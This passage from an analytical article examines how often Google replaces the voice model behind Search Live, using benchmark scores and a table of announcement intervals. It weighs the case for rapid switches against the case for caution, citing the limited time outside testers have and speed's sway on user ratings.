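According to the announcement, Gemini 4 Live at its highest thinking level also scored 79.6% on the second version of τ-Voice, a test of simulated customer service calls, compared with 65.1% for its predecessor. That predecessor was almost certainly Extended Thinking, not the model Search Live had been using. On the first version, Extended Thinking scored 68.6% and Gemini 3.8 Live only 30.1%.

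The change of test version can't plausibly explain such a jump. τ-Voice makes up a quarter of Artificial Analysis's index, so a rise from 30% to 65% would have lifted Gemini 3.8 Live's index score by almost nine points, but the score rose by 1.5 points when Artificial Analysis adopted the second version.

Google hasn't disclosed which thinking level it uses for Gemini 4 Live in Search Live, so the improvement there could be larger or smaller than the 14.5 points between the two published scores. At the highest level, users would have moved from a model that was weak at complicated tasks to one that is good at them, but they might not get the 0.39-second replies. At a low level, they would get the speed but perhaps much less of the reasoning.

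### The intervals between models

Google has announced four model changes in Search Live, with three intervals between them. The table also includes the first public version.

| Model in Search Live | Announced | Days until the next announced model |
|---|---|---|
| First version, a custom Gemini model | 18 June 2025 | 177 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio | 12 December 2025 | 104 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 26 March 2026 | 173 |
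| Gemini 3.8 Live | 15 September 2026 | 78 |
| Gemini 4 Live | 2 December 2026 | – |

The latest of the three intervals between model changes is the shortest, but this is weak evidence that Google is speeding up. If the order were random, the last interval would be the shortest one time in three. The intervals also have not shortened steadily, since the second was the longest.

The intervals are also of little use for predicting the next model, which would arrive in mid-February 2027 after another 78 days or in late May after another 173. Google may have adjusted its custom models between these dates without announcing it, so users could have experienced more changes than the table lists.

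All four times Google changed the model behind Search Live, it announced the change on the day it released the new model to developers. The intervals between changes therefore seem to depend on when Google finishes a voice model rather than on any schedule for Search Live.

Google releases its text models even more often. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, counted four releases in Google's Flash series of small, fast models between May and early September. The average interval between them was about 35 days, less than half of Search Live's shortest interval.

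Google's development methods may partly explain the pace of its deployments. Google said that AI agents working in long loops had "further accelerated" Gemini 3.8 Flash by repeatedly testing and refining the underlying models. If its voice models benefit from the same work, they could start to arrive more often as well, but Google has not made that claim about the Live models.

### How new models reach typed search

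On 2 September 2026, thirteen days before the voice switch, Google brought Gemini 3.8 Flash to AI Mode. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode Using Gemini 3.8 Flash*, reported that it was available worldwide, but only to Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers. They had to tap a plus icon and pick the model from a menu, so they could keep using another model if they preferred.

All Search Live users got Gemini 3.8 Live on release day, whether or not they paid, and none could keep the old model.

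The contrast is real, but it isn't a general rule about text and voice. In December 2025, Google made a new text model the default in AI Mode worldwide. With Gemini 3, it also planned to automatically send American subscribers' hard questions to Gemini 3 and simpler ones to faster models. According to PPC Land, Gemini 3 was running in Search from its launch day.

Google does change typed search for everyone without asking, but AI Mode also has a menu that lets Google offer a new model to volunteers first. Those volunteers can ask two models the same question and complain if the new one is worse. Search Live has no such menu, so its users can't compare each new model with another.

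### Why everyone got the voice model at once

Google hasn't explained why it released Gemini 3.8 Live this way, but it said it had built the model for scale and low cost, which makes a free worldwide release easier to afford. According to Shao, Google also said on its second-quarter earnings call that its computing power was still in short supply. Developers' use of its models had grown from about 16 billion to 22 billion tokens a minute in one quarter.

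Under that pressure, moving every Search Live user to one inexpensive model makes sense, because running two would mean reserving spare capacity for busy periods on both. This is an inference from Google's statements. One weakness is that Google gave Gemini 3.8 Flash only to subscribers, even though it was also low-priced.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's low price per token may be misleading. According to Shao, Artificial Analysis found that an average task at the high reasoning setting was roughly 40% more expensive on Gemini 3.8 Flash than on version 3.7. Google charged the same for each token, but the newer model wrote more and took more steps. By contrast, Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 3.8 Live cost about half as much to run as its predecessor. This difference could well have led Google to make different decisions about its text and voice models. It is unknown whether Gemini 4 Live is also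 cheaper to run in Search Live.

The lack of a model menu is a simpler explanation, but it only explains why users couldn't choose a model, not why they all got the same one at once. A menu would be awkward in a feature for people whose hands are busy, and most of them wouldn't know which model to pick. Even without a menu, Google could have started with one country or a tenth of users, because it can assign models to accounts from its own servers.

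Competition probably added some urgency. Shao described a difficult summer for Google, which missed its June target for its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and was publicly mocked by Meta's chief AI officer. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's best model at the time, ranked tenth on Artificial Analysis's main index. Those problems concerned text models. In voice, Google was narrowly ahead in September, but OpenAI and two other companies had overtaken it by mid-November. Their lead may have prompted Google to release Gemini 4 Live quickly, but Google has not said so, and the model may simply have been ready.

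### The case for replacing models quickly

Delaying the release of a better model leaves people using a worse one. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live completed about 75% of simple spoken tasks and Gemini 3.8 Live about 93%. If the difference was similar in Search Live, a three-month trial before the September switch would have meant three more months of failures that Google already knew how to prevent. Quick releases also let Google fix its mistakes sooner, including any introduced with the previous model.

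Besides Search Live and the Gemini app, Gemini 4 Live runs the voice mode of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, and will run on smart glasses due out the following week. Because these products share a model, if it often mishears a certain accent, complaints from users of any one product can lead to a fix that helps them all.

A fault in a shared model appears at the same time in every product that uses it. If an update makes the model worse at recognising a language, for example, people can't avoid the problem by switching from Search Live to Gemini Live.

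### The case for caution

Outside testers had little time with Gemini 3.8 Live. Its model card is dated nine days after the switch, which left 69 days before the replacement. Common Sense Media's test of Google's AI search features earlier in 2026 took 43 days. A test of that length that began on 15 September would have ended in late October, leaving about five weeks to analyse the results, publish them and get a response from Google before the model was replaced.

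Such findings would keep some value, because successive models often share weaknesses. Oumi's study of AI Overviews benefited from a change of model because it covered both the old and new models. Researchers can only do this if they have results from before the switch. Without advance notice, they would have to test Search Live continuously to be sure of having them.

The other objection is that a new model disrupts people who are used to the old one. Someone who uses Search Live every day learns its faults, such as confusing two similar part numbers or needing a moment before a follow-up question. A new model may fix those faults and bring others. A user who mutters questions while working might have found that Gemini 3.8 Live, which can ignore background talk, no longer answered some of them. A subscriber with a similar complaint about Gemini 3.8 Flash could choose another model from the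 menu, but a Search Live user could only adapt, type instead of speaking, or stop using it.

This is a minor annoyance for most spoken searches, where the argument for speed is stronger. But for questions about medicines, money or repairs that could injure someone, a small drop in accuracy matters more than a natural voice or a faster reply.

Google might not notice such a drop from its users' reactions. *Gemini 4 Neon shows how speed skews arena scores* (O’Shei, 2026) discussed an analysis of blind votes on text models, in which speed influenced the votes nearly as much as ability did, largely because people often voted before the answers had finished. Spoken answers arrive at talking pace, so the effect may be different in Search Live. But Artificial Analysis also found that people tend to prefer voice models that reply sooner. If Google judged Gemini 4 Live mainly by how much people enjoyed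 using it, the shorter delay alone could make it look like an improvement.

Google very likely tests its models on more than that, and it may try them on a small share of users before announcing them, as large websites commonly do. Neither helps outsiders if Google keeps the results private. Google could keep its current pace and still answer much of this criticism if, at each switch, it asked the old and new versions of Search Live the same few thousand spoken questions and published how many each got right.
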